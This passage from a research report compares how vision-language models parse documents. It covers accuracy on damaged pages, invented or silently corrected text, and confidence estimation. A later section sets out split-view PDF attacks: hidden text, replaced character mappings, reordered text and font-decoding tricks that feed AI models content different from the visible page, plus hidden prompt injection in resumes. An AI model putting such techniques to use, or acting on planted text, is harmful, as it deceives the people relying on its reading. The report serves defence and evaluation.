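| TeleOCR, a specialised parser (August) | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| WeVisDoc-4B, a specialised parser (September) | 79.6 | 78.0 | 69.1 |

Some of the fall on real captures comes from images that are hard even for people to read. Two people examined the pages most likely to cause trouble and found 83 captures whose text they could not reliably make out, mostly photographs of very long pages. Excluding these captures raised the real-capture score by an average of 2.3 points for the 51 models in that analysis, roughly a fifth of the average fall.

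The clean scores are more surprising, since they averaged only 68.8 on perfect images. The pages are probably harder than most office documents, because they mix formulas, sidebars and unusual layouts. Scores also varied much more by document type than between clean and damaged copies. Over all three versions, the average ranged from 42.0 on certificates to 82.9 on academic pages.

These scores don't translate directly into a rate of wrong facts, because one wrong digit on a page of 3,000 characters lowers the text score by only about 0.03 points. On a clean shipping document, GLM-OCR transcribed a total of $426,370 as $420,370, although it transcribed the amount in words correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed a clearly legible growth figure of 11% as 112% on a page with simulated uneven lighting, but read it correctly on the clean page and the real capture. Some mistakes of this kind occur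 when the model invents or "corrects" text.

A low score can also exaggerate how poorly a model reads. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.0 on real captures and 70.0 on clean pages. Photographing a page is unlikely to make it more legible, so the difference may come from how the model formatted its output or from variation between runs.

### Which kinds of damage hurt most?

In *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested each type of damage separately. They printed 1,355 pages from OmniDocBench, a widely used collection of digital documents, and captured every page under five conditions: scanned, photographed in poor light, photographed on a screen, photographed after the paper was bent or crumpled, and photographed at an angle. The scans had some defects, such as staples and slight slants. The team replaced photographs that were too blurred to read.

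The next table averages the scores that Cui and colleagues report for 20 systems, using the same kind of score as PureDocBench.

| Type of system | Scan | Poor light | Photo of screen | Warped paper | Angled photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General VLMs (6) | 88.1 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Specialised VLMs (12) | 89.5 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Older pipeline tools (2) | 77.5 | 69.8 | 65.3 | 59.2 | 39.6 |

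Changes to the page's shape lowered scores the most, especially for the older tools. One of these, PP-StructureV3, fell from 84.7 on scans to 38.0 on angled photographs. Poor lighting was much less of a problem, probably because dim letters stay in their usual places.

Shape matters so much because many parsers first draw upright rectangles around the blocks on a page, then read each block separately. If a page tilts by three degrees, one end of a 170 mm line of text is about 9 mm higher than the other, but lines of ten-point type are only 4 or 5 mm apart. An upright rectangle that contains the whole line will also contain parts of its neighbours. In a table, the right-hand end of one row may be level with the left-hand end of another, so a parser that groups cells by vertical position could match Larkfield's envelopes with the price of its paper.

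Software can correct a simple tilt by rotating the image, but no single rotation can fix the distortion caused by a curved page or by perspective. When a page curves towards a book's spine, different parts of a line slope by different amounts. Perspective squeezes distant lines together.

In *DocPTBench*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) blame this reliance on rectangles for the poor results of specialised parsers on photographed pages. They tested models on 981 digital documents and 1,381 altered images of them. Only 400 of the altered images are real photographs, showing 100 of the documents under four conditions each, and the rest were simulated with software.

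They also ran all the altered images through a commercial tool that flattens pages. For English pages, the edit distance of the specialised parser PaddleOCR-VL was 10.5% on the original documents, 37.5% on the photographed versions and 15.9% on the photographed versions after flattening. Flattening removed about 80% of the increase. It could not remove blur or uneven lighting, which probably account for much of the rest.

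The use of rectangles in layout analysis can't be the whole explanation. Although DeepSeek-OCR converts a page directly to text without a separate layout stage, its edit distance on English pages rose from 13.4% to 54.4%, the biggest increase among the six specialised parsers. PaddleOCR-VL analyses the layout first, but in tests by Cui and colleagues, its score on angled photographs rose from 77.5 in the original version to 91.7 in version 1.5, which is the same size as the original. Cui and colleagues suggest that training on varied and distorted pages may matter more than model size, and these results are consistent with that.

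### General models or specialised parsers?

On average, general VLMs lose less accuracy on damaged pages than models built only for documents. Du and colleagues found an average loss on photographed pages of 18% for general models and 25% for specialised ones, apparently in percentage points of edit distance. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, general models lost 9.3 points on real captures, compared with 14.2 for specialised parsers that work in stages and 13.0 for those that convert the page directly. General models have probably seen a wider range of messy images in training.

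However, some general models do very badly. On the English pages in DocPTBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's edit distance rose only from 14.8% to 18.2%, while Kimi-VL's rose from 36.5% to 69.6%, which was worse than any specialised parser. Buyers should therefore check the results for a particular model rather than rely on its category.

Specialised parsers can also be good value. TeleOCR has the best PureDocBench score on clean pages. MinerU2.5-Pro, with 1.2 billion parameters, averages 70.07 over the three versions, nearly the same as the 70.10 of Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion. An organisation that has to run its own model, as T-Tech does, may find MinerU2.5-Pro far cheaper for clean digital files. A bank whose customers send phone photographs has more reason to pay for a strong general model.

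Neither type is best at everything. GLM-5.3-Flash has the highest overall average, 79.69, but that average leaves out reading order, where it scores only 60.4 and TeleOCR scores 75.1. Reading order matters in a two-column contract, where a misplaced paragraph could attach an exception to the wrong clause.

Cui and colleagues' results show that the best compact specialised models consistently beat much larger general ones on damaged pages. They claim this of compact specialised models in general, but the average specialised model did worse than the average general one under every condition except scanning. The team works at Baidu, whose PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored highest, at 93.2. On PureDocBench, which another team built, the same model scored 64.5 on clean pages and 54.2 on real captures.

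Eight specialised models appear in both benchmarks in the same version. All eight scored 11 to 29 points lower on PureDocBench's clean pages than on the Baidu team's damaged ones, and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 had the biggest gap. PureDocBench's pages must be harder, but familiarity may also play a part. Developers have been able to optimise for OmniDocBench for some time, while PureDocBench uses newly generated pages, partly to avoid overlap with training data. A parser may read a damaged page of a familiar kind better than a clean page of an unfamiliar kind, so a published score can't replace a trial on an organisation's own documents.

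Organisations should repeat that trial when they upgrade, because a newer model can score lower. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, scored 59.2 on real captures, while Qwen3.5-27B, released two months earlier, scored 65.9. Qwen3.8-27B then reached 73.6 in August. PureDocBench covers models released up to September 2026, so its results are much more current than those of the French and DocPTBench tests, but companies have released stronger models since.

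### From one field to a whole document

An accounts department usually needs every important field in a document to be right. Suppose a loan file has 40 fields and a model reads each one correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 40 are right is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a model reads each field with 99% accuracy and errors are independent, about two-thirds of files with 40 fields would be free of errors. That share would fall to 13% at 95% accuracy and rise to 96% at 99.9%. For 99% of files to be free of errors, the model could make only about one mistake in every 4,000 fields.

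Real errors are not independent, because many share a cause. A blurred photograph affects every field on the page, and a parser that misidentifies a table's columns can misplace all the numbers in it. Errors also spread from one answer to the next, as in the French conversations. In one PureDocBench shipping document, GLM-OCR wrote the recipient's address twice, with the same wrong postcode both times. A model that misreads part of a supplier's standard layout may repeat the mistake on every invoice from that supplier.

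The share of files without errors can depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. A thousand loan files contain 40,000 fields, so at 99% accuracy 400 fields are wrong. If all 400 are in ten unreadable photographs, 990 files have no errors. If they are all in one difficult field, such as the account number, 400 files have one error each and 600 have none. Field accuracy of 99% can therefore mean that anywhere from 60% to 99% of files are correct, and the 67% from the calculation is close to the bottom of that range.

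The remedy depends on where the errors occur. If they are confined to ten customers' files, the bank can ask those customers for better photographs. If they are confined to the account number, someone has to check that field in every file, even though the model reads the other 39 fields perfectly.

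## When do they write something the page does not say?

A VLM can misread a digit, but it can also write text that has no basis on the page. Suppose a coffee stain completely covers the payment terms on a Larkfield invoice, and the model fills in "30 days" because those terms are common on invoices. Suppose the same invoice also has the clearly printed reference PAPRE-204, and the model writes PAPER-204, replacing legible text with something more plausible. An unstained copy would prevent the first error but not the second.

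Researchers often call both failures hallucination. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, use the word for plausible text that the image contradicts or doesn't support. Mistaking a worn "e" for a "c" is an ordinary recognition error by their definition.

### Why expectations can outweigh the page

A VLM chooses each token using both the page and its expectations about language. A rough calculation shows how the expectations can win. Suppose the image makes PAPRE 50 times as likely as PAPER, while ordinary English makes PAPER 1,000 times as likely as PAPRE. Multiplying the two gives

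odds of PAPER over PAPRE = 1/50 × 1,000 = 20

so the model writes PAPER. If a sharper image favoured PAPRE by 10,000 to 1, the odds would fall to 1/10 and the model would copy the reference correctly. If a stain covered the word, the image would favour neither spelling and the expectations alone would decide. A real VLM doesn't calculate the two parts separately, but the example shows how one mechanism can produce both failures.

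A model may also guess more when it has less visual detail. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this with DeepSeek-OCR, a model that can compress a page into very few visual tokens. In its most compressed mode, it scored 88.0% on clean images of ordinary English and 19.8% on pages of random letters. In the least compressed of the three modes tested, it scored 97.9% on the ordinary English and 61.7% on the random letters. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional OCR system, scored 89.5% on the random letters, about five points below its score on ordinary text.

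DeepSeek-OCR also changed single words in ordinary sentences, which are much closer to the text of a contract than pages of random letters are. It turned "ayreadl" into "already" and "Squeaker" into "Square".

### Filling in what nobody can see

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that tests whether models leave a gap when they can't read something. Its 400 test items are based on identity cards, invoices, receipts and prescriptions, with blur or other damage added by software. A model should transcribe clear characters, transcribe and mark as unclear any partly hidden ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for any that nobody could identify.

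The score averages three measures of similarity to the correct text, for clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer. GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6. Newer models have replaced all three.

GPT-4o scored 36.1 on the unclear characters but only 22.8 on the clear ones. It reads ordinary documents far better than that, so it probably lost many points for not sorting the characters as the test required. These scores therefore don't mean that the models invented two-thirds of the text.

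He and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters to follow the rule. It scored 52.2 after training on worked examples, and 58.1 after further training that rewarded correct transcriptions and correctly placed gaps. Its scores on standard OCR tasks hardly changed. Developers can apparently teach a model to leave gaps, although only this one, of the models compared, was trained on the test's format. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the paper gives identical results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models without this training, which must be a mistake.

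Gardella and colleagues studied real damage in 175 page images from an archive of over three million pages, mostly produced during Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The images come from microfilm and contain only black and white, so some regions are unreadable. They measured character error rate, the edit distance divided by the length of the correct text.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with its reasoning mode on, had the lowest median rate, 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional system. But Qwen3.6's mean was 11.17%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.23%, because it did very badly on a minority of pages. Some models skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same text over and over, often after a long row of dots.

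The low median also hid invented text. Where nothing was readable, most of the VLMs compared wrote plausible words. The words differed between models, which suggests that they did not come from the image. The models did this even when prompted to mark unreadable text and not to invent anything. In lists of names, some models added people who were not there, even when the print was clear. They also replaced people and countries with others, usually where the original was legible.

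Such errors barely affect the score. Adding the 14 characters of "Carlos Pereira" to a page of 2,000 characters raises the error rate by 0.7 percentage points. Yet historians and human rights investigators use these archives to identify victims, and an invented entry could link a real person to events they had nothing to do with. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so their study doesn't show how often they occur.

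### Why fluent errors are hard to spot

If traditional OCR reads "Paraguay" as "Par4guay", a spelling checker will flag the error and a reader will probably notice it, but neither will catch it if a VLM writes "Uruguay" instead. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLMs with two traditional OCR systems on old Greek and Arabic books. When the VLMs replaced a word, the result was more often a real word than when the traditional systems did. A search for the original word would then miss the page, and the transcription would show no sign of the error.

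Spelling correction isn't consistent either. In the Uruguayan documents, Qwen3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept another, "permamentes", so a historian can't assume that a transcription either preserves or corrects the original spelling.

### FaithC4: replacing what is legible

Lee and colleagues at Amazon built a benchmark, FaithC4, to measure this kind of rewriting. It has 1,455 single-page documents: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They took text from the web, altered about 5% of the characters on each page and rendered the result as a clean PDF, keeping an unaltered copy for comparison. The altered text is the correct answer, so a model that restores the original word has made an error.

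They altered words by scrambling the letters ("standard" becomes "sdanartd"), substituting lookalike letters ("stsndord"), or substituting random letters ("xkpmewqi"). They did not scramble the Chinese pages, because Chinese has no spaces between words.

Their main measure is word error rate. If a transcription of a 600-word page has three wrong words, two missing and one extra, its rate is 6 ÷ 600, or 1%. For Chinese, the researchers counted characters instead.

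The test covered 15 systems: eight general VLMs, five VLMs specialised for OCR and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR. On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for traditional OCR, 3.42 for the specialised VLMs and 6.90 for the general ones. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception among the general models, with a rise of at most 0.23 points. An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted its advantage over Qwen3.5-4B, which had a lower error rate on clean pages (0.22% against 0.34%). Scrambling raised Qwen3.5-4B's error rate by 2.29 points.

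### How often do models rewrite?

The paper's best-known figures for how often systems rewrote scrambled words are 0% for traditional OCR, 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B and 0.00% for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper describes these as shares of all the scrambled words, but they must be shares of the errors, because the four categories in the underlying table are all errors and add up to 100%. Multiplying each figure by the system's error rate on scrambled words gives a rough estimate of how often it restored the original.

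| System | Scrambled words it got wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words restored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0.00% | 0% |
| docTR (traditional) | 0.80% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
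| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

On this estimate, olmOCR-2-7B silently corrected about one scrambled word in 35. An average English page had about 44 scrambled words, so it made slightly more than one correction per page. InternVL3.5-4B corrected more words, but corrections made up a smaller share of its errors.

The zero for Gemini 3 Flash shows that a VLM can avoid rewriting. Lee and colleagues don't explain how the model does so. Size alone is probably not the reason, because larger Qwen models did not consistently copy altered text better than smaller ones.

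In a separate experiment in the paper, Qwen3-VL-4B had to name a single highlighted word. It gave the original word instead of the altered one for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters, but never for random letters, which resemble no real word. These are shares of all the words tested, including those it got right. They are higher than the 1.2% in the table partly because the task was harder for the model, which failed to copy 31% of the scrambled words exactly. The rate reached 10% for six-letter words and fell to zero for words of eight or more letters. A rate of up to 65% also appears in the paper but doesn't match any of its tables.

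In this experiment, the model's attention to a scrambled word was generally higher than to the original in the early and late layers, so the odd spelling did affect its processing. How far the scrambling had changed the model's internal representation of the word mattered more. Of 20 rewrites, 19 were among the quarter of words with the smallest change. This fits the idea that the model restores a scrambled word when it still resembles a familiar one, but 20 cases from one small model are limited evidence.

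### Errors in words nobody altered

Altering a few words also caused errors elsewhere on the page. When some words were scrambled, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. On an average English page, that means about 16 errors among 555 unaltered words, up from about two. Most of the page's errors would be in unaltered words, since the 44 scrambled words would contain fewer than two.

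For Gemini 3 Flash, the error rate on unaltered words rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%. Lee and colleagues suggest that rewriting and the added errors in the surrounding text share a cause, because models that rewrote more also tended to make more of these errors. But their count includes missing words as well as misread ones, so skipped lines on a few pages could explain part of the increase.

In the single-word experiment, the model sometimes answered with a prominent word from elsewhere in the document. For example, when the highlighted word was an altered version of "health" in a listing for a keto diet audiobook, it answered "keto". If a model made the same mistake with a contract, it could give the main party's name in place of a subsidiary's.

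### Other languages

Lee and colleagues conclude that traditional OCR copies most faithfully and general VLMs least faithfully in all three languages. The English results support this, but the Chinese and Korean results are less clear. On the Chinese pages, Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered text than on unaltered text, while the specialised LightOnOCR-2-1B made more. On the Korean pages, random letters hurt Tesseract more than any other system, and Tesseract already had a word error rate of 40% on the unaltered pages.

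The Greek and Arabic study independently supports the basic contrast. Altering characters in Greek text raised the character error rate by 13 to 42 points for the VLMs and by 3 to 6 points for traditional OCR. For Arabic, the increases were 11 to 26 points and 3 to 6 points. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the VLMs might be misreading unfamiliar sequences of letters rather than rewriting them. They also found that the causes of errors differ between models. When olmOCR-2-7B substituted a whole Greek word, it relied less on the image than when it confused similar letters, but Qwen3-VL-8B relied on it more.

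### What a silent correction can cost

Suppose Larkfield is the supplier in a signed contract that says "The Supplier shall now be liable for late delivery." The drafter may have meant "not", which is much more common in that position. If a VLM transcribes the word as "not", the clause reads smoothly, and a lawyer who asks about late delivery will be told that Larkfield isn't liable. The lawyer won't find out that the signed page says the opposite, or that the parties may dispute what they agreed.

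FaithC4 doesn't test this exact case, because its altered words have at least four letters and usually aren't real words. The substitutions in the Uruguayan documents are closer to it. But the reference PAPRE-204 closely resembles a scrambled word in FaithC4, and if a model changed it to PAPER-204, the payment might never be matched to its invoice.

Telling the model not to correct anything reduced the extra errors from altered text by roughly 30 to 50% for two small Qwen models, although both made slightly more errors on clean pages. Running OCR as a separate step may also help. Lee and colleagues tested systems on 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes. OCR followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median F1 of 93.5%, compared with 68.6% for VLMs working directly from the images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the VLMs were all small and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a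 much stronger model.

Other technical fixes don't work reliably across languages. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two methods that push a model to rely more on the image. One improved Qwen's Greek transcriptions but made its Arabic ones worse, while the other improved only the Arabic. Using a language model to correct transcriptions without seeing the page improved the results of four of seven systems in Greek but worsened those of six of seven in Arabic.

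### Can a model signal doubt?

These errors would matter less if models flagged their guesses. The simplest approach is to instruct them to. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) told two open models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never did. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' study of financial charts and documents, models gave high confidence to most of their wrong answers.

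A useful confidence score should rank right answers above wrong ones and be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared seven methods and found that some of the simpler ones ranked answers fairly well but were badly calibrated. A bank that used one of these and automatically accepted every answer above 0.8 would have little idea how many errors it was accepting.

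Better estimates came from probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. In one test especially relevant to invented text, the researchers replaced each chart with a random image and looked for answers whose first token stayed the same, a sign that the model may have ignored the chart. On the broadest benchmark, only 42% of the 14,736 original answers in this group were right, but the models' stated confidence in them averaged 91%. Estimates from a probe called BICR, whose training includes comparing the model's state with and without the image, averaged 49%. Some first tokens would stay the same by chance, particularly in multiple-choice questions, so the test identifies ignored charts only roughly.

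The combined results for the five models were poor, but Qwen3-VL-8B did much better on FinChart-Bench, an easy benchmark. With the best probe, it could have answered 49.6% of the questions automatically with no more than 5% errors. The researchers chose the probe's cutoff using the test results, so a bank that had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. On the English and Chinese financial documents, no probe allowed more than 4% of questions to be answered automatically at the same error limit.

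Yao and colleagues used probes to decide when a model should decline to answer. They counted a decision as right if the model answered correctly, or declined when its answer would have been wrong. With their best general method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the right decision 75.0% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 72.7%. They report an average improvement of 7.6%, but the gain over the best alternative for each model was only about three points for Qwen and one for Gemma. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers, which suggests that some information about uncertainty is lost before the model writes its answer.

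These probes need access to a model's internal state, which commercial APIs don't normally provide. They can also fail on unfamiliar material. One trained on charts, maps and web pages made the right choice only 54% of the time on other datasets. Many of the test questions were about text in everyday scenes, not business documents.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and trust an answer that keeps recurring. Yao and colleagues found that this worked across datasets better than most trained methods. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, found it weak on invoices and order forms. Many errors there were systematic, so the model gave the same wrong value every time.

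Jin and colleagues instead used evidence from outside the model to judge whether an answer is right. Their system checks whether the print is sharp, whether separate OCR agrees with the value, whether the value sits where that field usually appears, and whether a second VLM gives the same answer. They evaluated it with AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). The stated confidence of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74, depending on the dataset, while the full system reached 0.92 to nearly 1.

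When at most 10% of approved fields could be wrong, the system could approve 49 to 72% of fields automatically, compared with at most 7% using the models' stated confidence. With a 5% limit, it could approve 28% of fields on real invoices. Both error rates are far too high for account numbers. Checking format and arithmetic helped little, partly because the wrong values were in the correct format.

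The system also needs past documents with verified answers, and it works best on layouts it has seen before, so it would probably send an invoice in a new layout to a person. That is safe, but handling new layouts is a main reason for using a VLM.

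## How can a PDF show a person one thing and a model another?

The text a model receives from a PDF may differ from what a person sees, so even a model that copies its input perfectly can contradict the page. Liu and Ming call such a file a split-view PDF. They found 25 ways to make one, and every commercial AI service they tested was vulnerable to at least 12 of them. These methods use PDF features that also have legitimate uses, so software can't simply refuse every file that contains them.

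### Why PDF keeps drawing and text separate

A single shape drawn on a PDF page can represent more than one character. Andrew Kirkpatrick of Adobe gives the example of "fi", which some fonts draw as one joined shape. A font can therefore include a table that translates its codes into characters. A viewer doesn't need this table to draw the page. An extraction program uses it to turn the joined shape back into two letters, so that a search for "profit" finds the word.

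The PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF* describes several related features. An author can attach replacement text to part of a page, for instance to correct an OCR error or supply the words shown in a picture. OCR software often places invisible characters over a scanned page so that people can select and copy the text. The file can also record a reading order separate from the order in which a program paints objects onto the page.

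People who can't see the page depend on these features. A screen reader, which reads documents aloud, needs characters rather than shapes. The web standards body W3C explains that such software can't extract words from a page that is only a scanned image. W3C's *User Agent Support Notes for PDF Techniques* lists other uses for extractable content, including search, indexing, copying and conversion to other formats.

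Mismatches can also occur unintentionally. PDF/A is a version of the format for archives, and its basic level, "b", guarantees only that a document will always look the same. According to Hendall's *Why PDF/A's conformance level "b" fails machine reading* (2026), this level doesn't require fonts to include the translation table, while a stricter level, "u", does. Without the table, an extraction program has to guess. It may return nothing, obvious nonsense, or plausible text that is wrong, with no error message for the last. Hendall works for a company that sells PDF software, but a test by an accessibility organisation supports his point. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared Gemini's transcription of a PDF with the file's text layer. The text layer contained faults, so the testers had to settle disagreements by looking at the printed page.

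### Four ways to split a page

Liu and Ming group their 25 methods, which they call extraction gaps, into four families.

| Family | Gaps | Source of the mismatch | Needs hidden text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced meaning | 3 | The file declares text that differs from the visible characters | No |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains extra text that nobody can see | Yes |
| Changed reading order | 3 | The file stores visible text in a different order from the page | No |
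| Font decoding | 8 | Font information is missing, so programs guess the characters | No |

**Replaced meaning** abuses the translation table or the replacement text. A Larkfield invoice could show the supplier's real account number, so a clerk checking the page would find nothing wrong, while software extracting the text would get a fraudster's number.

**Hidden text** may match the background colour, be too small to read, lie outside the page or behind a picture, or be on a layer that is switched off. Many extraction programs return it because they read the stored characters without checking whether they are visible.

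With a **changed reading order**, the file contains the same words and numbers as the visible page but stores them in a different order. Suppose the invoice lists envelopes at £900 and paper at £3,100. If the file stores the two item names first and then the two prices in reverse order, an extraction program may return "Envelopes, Paper, £3,100, £900". A model could then attach the wrong price to each item.

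**Font decoding** exploits the guesswork that Hendall describes. In one of Liu and Ming's test files, the page shows ABC but some programs extract CAB. In another, some programs return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead of the plain text on the page. An attacker has less control with this method because the result depends on which program reads the file.

Three of the four families, which include 14 of the 25 gaps, therefore need no hidden text. A filter that removes invisible text can't stop them.

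Liu and Ming searched for gaps systematically, using a language model to find places in a machine-readable description of the PDF format where two programs might reasonably behave differently. They then generated 532 groups of test files. In 72 groups, different programs extracted different text. Many of these had the same cause, and merging them left 25 gaps. There are probably others, since they don't claim to have covered everything a PDF program can do.

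### What the tests measured

Liu and Ming first tested the 25 gaps without an AI model. They ran a small file for each gap through 16 PDF processing stacks, of which ten both draw pages and extract text and six prepare text for other software. Every gap caused a mismatch in at least one stack. Adobe Acrobat did best, with mismatches on 9 gaps, while PDFium, an open-source library, had mismatches on 22.

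The second test used seven commercial services through their official APIs, with models current in March 2026. The researchers wrote one-page documents with false content only in the extracted text. They gave the models ordinary tasks, either summarising a short news story, such as one about a public library reopening after repairs, or answering a question from the document. In one example, the page shows the review code LARK-27, but the extracted text reads LARK-27XQ9.

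The services exposed between 12 (Gemini 3) and 21 (GPT-5.4) of the 25 gaps. A gap counted after a single success in ten calls, which could have exaggerated rare failures. However, of the 169 combinations of service, gap and task that worked at all, 161 worked at least eight times out of ten. The researchers read every successful summary by hand and excluded any in which the model only warned about hidden text.

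To check whether the models were inventing the false claims, Liu and Ming removed the gap between the visible page and the extracted text in each document, leaving the page and the prompt unchanged. None of the 1,260 control runs produced the false claim or answer. The false outputs therefore almost certainly came from the altered extraction, not from the kind of invention that VLMs show on damaged pages.

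These figures count types of gap, so exposing 21 of 25 types doesn't mean that a service misreads 84% of PDFs. The planted strings were harmless claims and wrong answers, so the study measures corrupted reading but doesn't test whether models obey planted commands.

### Why the ingestion stack mattered more than the model

The same model often exposed different gaps depending on where people used it, so the model alone doesn't determine the outcome. The table shows how many gaps were exposed by different ways of accessing the same model.

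| Model | Developer's own API | Another company's cloud | Developer's web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | Not tested | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | Not tested | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | Not tested | 0 |

Kimi and Qwen each had 17 gaps through the API and 13 or 14 in web chat, although Qwen's web chat used a different model. No route was safer for every service, since Gemini did better in web chat than through the API and Claude did worse.

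On Azure, GPT-5.4 no longer exposed text that was off the page, tiny or squashed to zero height, and one of the reading-order gaps also disappeared. The replaced-meaning gaps and most of the font gaps remained. Azure apparently removes some text with an impossible size or position before the model receives it, but doesn't check whether the remaining text matches the page.

Comparing models from one company leads to the same conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in ability, yet they exposed the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each exposed 21, while GPT-5.5 exposed 18. The three that disappeared again involved text that was off the page, tiny or squashed, so OpenAI may have changed its extraction software at the same time as its model. Companies don't publish these details, so Liu and Ming had to infer them from the results. Web chats may also add their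 own instructions, so extraction may not explain every difference.

The result for Gemini's web chat depended on the length of the file. When the altered page was at the end of a 40- or 80-page document, the chat still exposed none of the gaps. At 120 pages it exposed 21, more than Gemini's API had on single pages. This is probably because the service uses page images for shorter files and extracted text for longer ones, perhaps to save money. Users get no sign of the switch, so a bank that tested the service on short invoices could wrongly conclude that it was safe for a 120-page loan agreement.

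Running a model on one's own computer doesn't solve the problem. The researchers checked what two popular desktop applications, Ollama and LM Studio, extracted from the test files and passed to their models. Ollama passed on the false content for 16 gaps and LM Studio for 17.

A model with excellent vision can still receive the false text, as Gemini did through its API despite the "native vision" that Google advertises. Requesting sharper page images from OpenAI doesn't help either, because it includes the extracted text at every level of visual detail. The current documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic names GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, newer models that Liu and Ming didn't test, so the March counts may not apply to them. But both models still receive text as well as images and have to resolve any conflict between them. A service that used only rendered pages would keep the false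 text out, though images can carry attacks too.

An organisation can at least test what text its own system extracts. Four test pages were enough to tell all 16 stacks apart, because each returned a different combination of text. The test is less useful for identifying the software behind commercial services, which may clean or rearrange the output. It can still show whether the model received the visible text, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

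### How common is hidden text?

Tests on purpose-built files don't show how often people try this. The best evidence comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 83,000 came between July 2024 and November 2025 from a system that matches applicants to jobs. The rest came from employers' applicant databases and went back to 2019.

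Their detector flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1% (1.19% in the first group and 0.91% in the second). Commands such as "Hire Me" were rare. In over 90% of the flagged resumes, the hidden text was only professional content, most often lists of skills. Some applicants had copied the requirements from a job advertisement. The resumes had no names or contact details, so the researchers could hardly check which of the hidden qualifications were false.

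The practice is older than AI screening. Between 2019 and 2023, the detector flagged 0.6 to 0.8% of the resumes in the employers' databases, probably because applicants were already trying to fool keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. But the estimated number of affected resumes in the job-matching system kept growing because more people were applying.

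The 1% rate that Zhang and colleagues report could be too high or too low, though they call it a conservative lower bound. They estimate that about 14% of the detector's flags are false alarms, and removing these would lower the rate to about 0.9%. They also checked 100 resumes that two detectors had cleared and found nothing hidden. With a sample that small, up to 3% of cleared resumes could still contain something hidden, and at 3% the detectors would have missed more affected resumes than they found.

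The study did not measure whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. It also covered only resumes, where applicants have an obvious motive and little to lose. No comparable count seems to exist for invoices, contracts or loan files, where fraud might be rarer but much more expensive.

### Can software detect it?

A filter that looks for suspicious wording will miss most of what applicants hide, because a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other part of a resume. Zhang and colleagues tested three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 resumes in total.

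Detectors work better when they take into account how the text looks on the page. The researchers built two that do this. One uses rules to find text that is almost invisible, then uses GPT-5 to judge whether someone hid it on purpose. The other gives GPT-5 the page images and the extracted text and has it identify what is missing from the images. An estimated 86% of the first detector's flags and 93% of the second's were correct. The second cost over a hundred times as much per file and sometimes reported that plainly visible text was hidden, so a VLM can also hallucinate when checking for hidden text.

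#### PhantomLint

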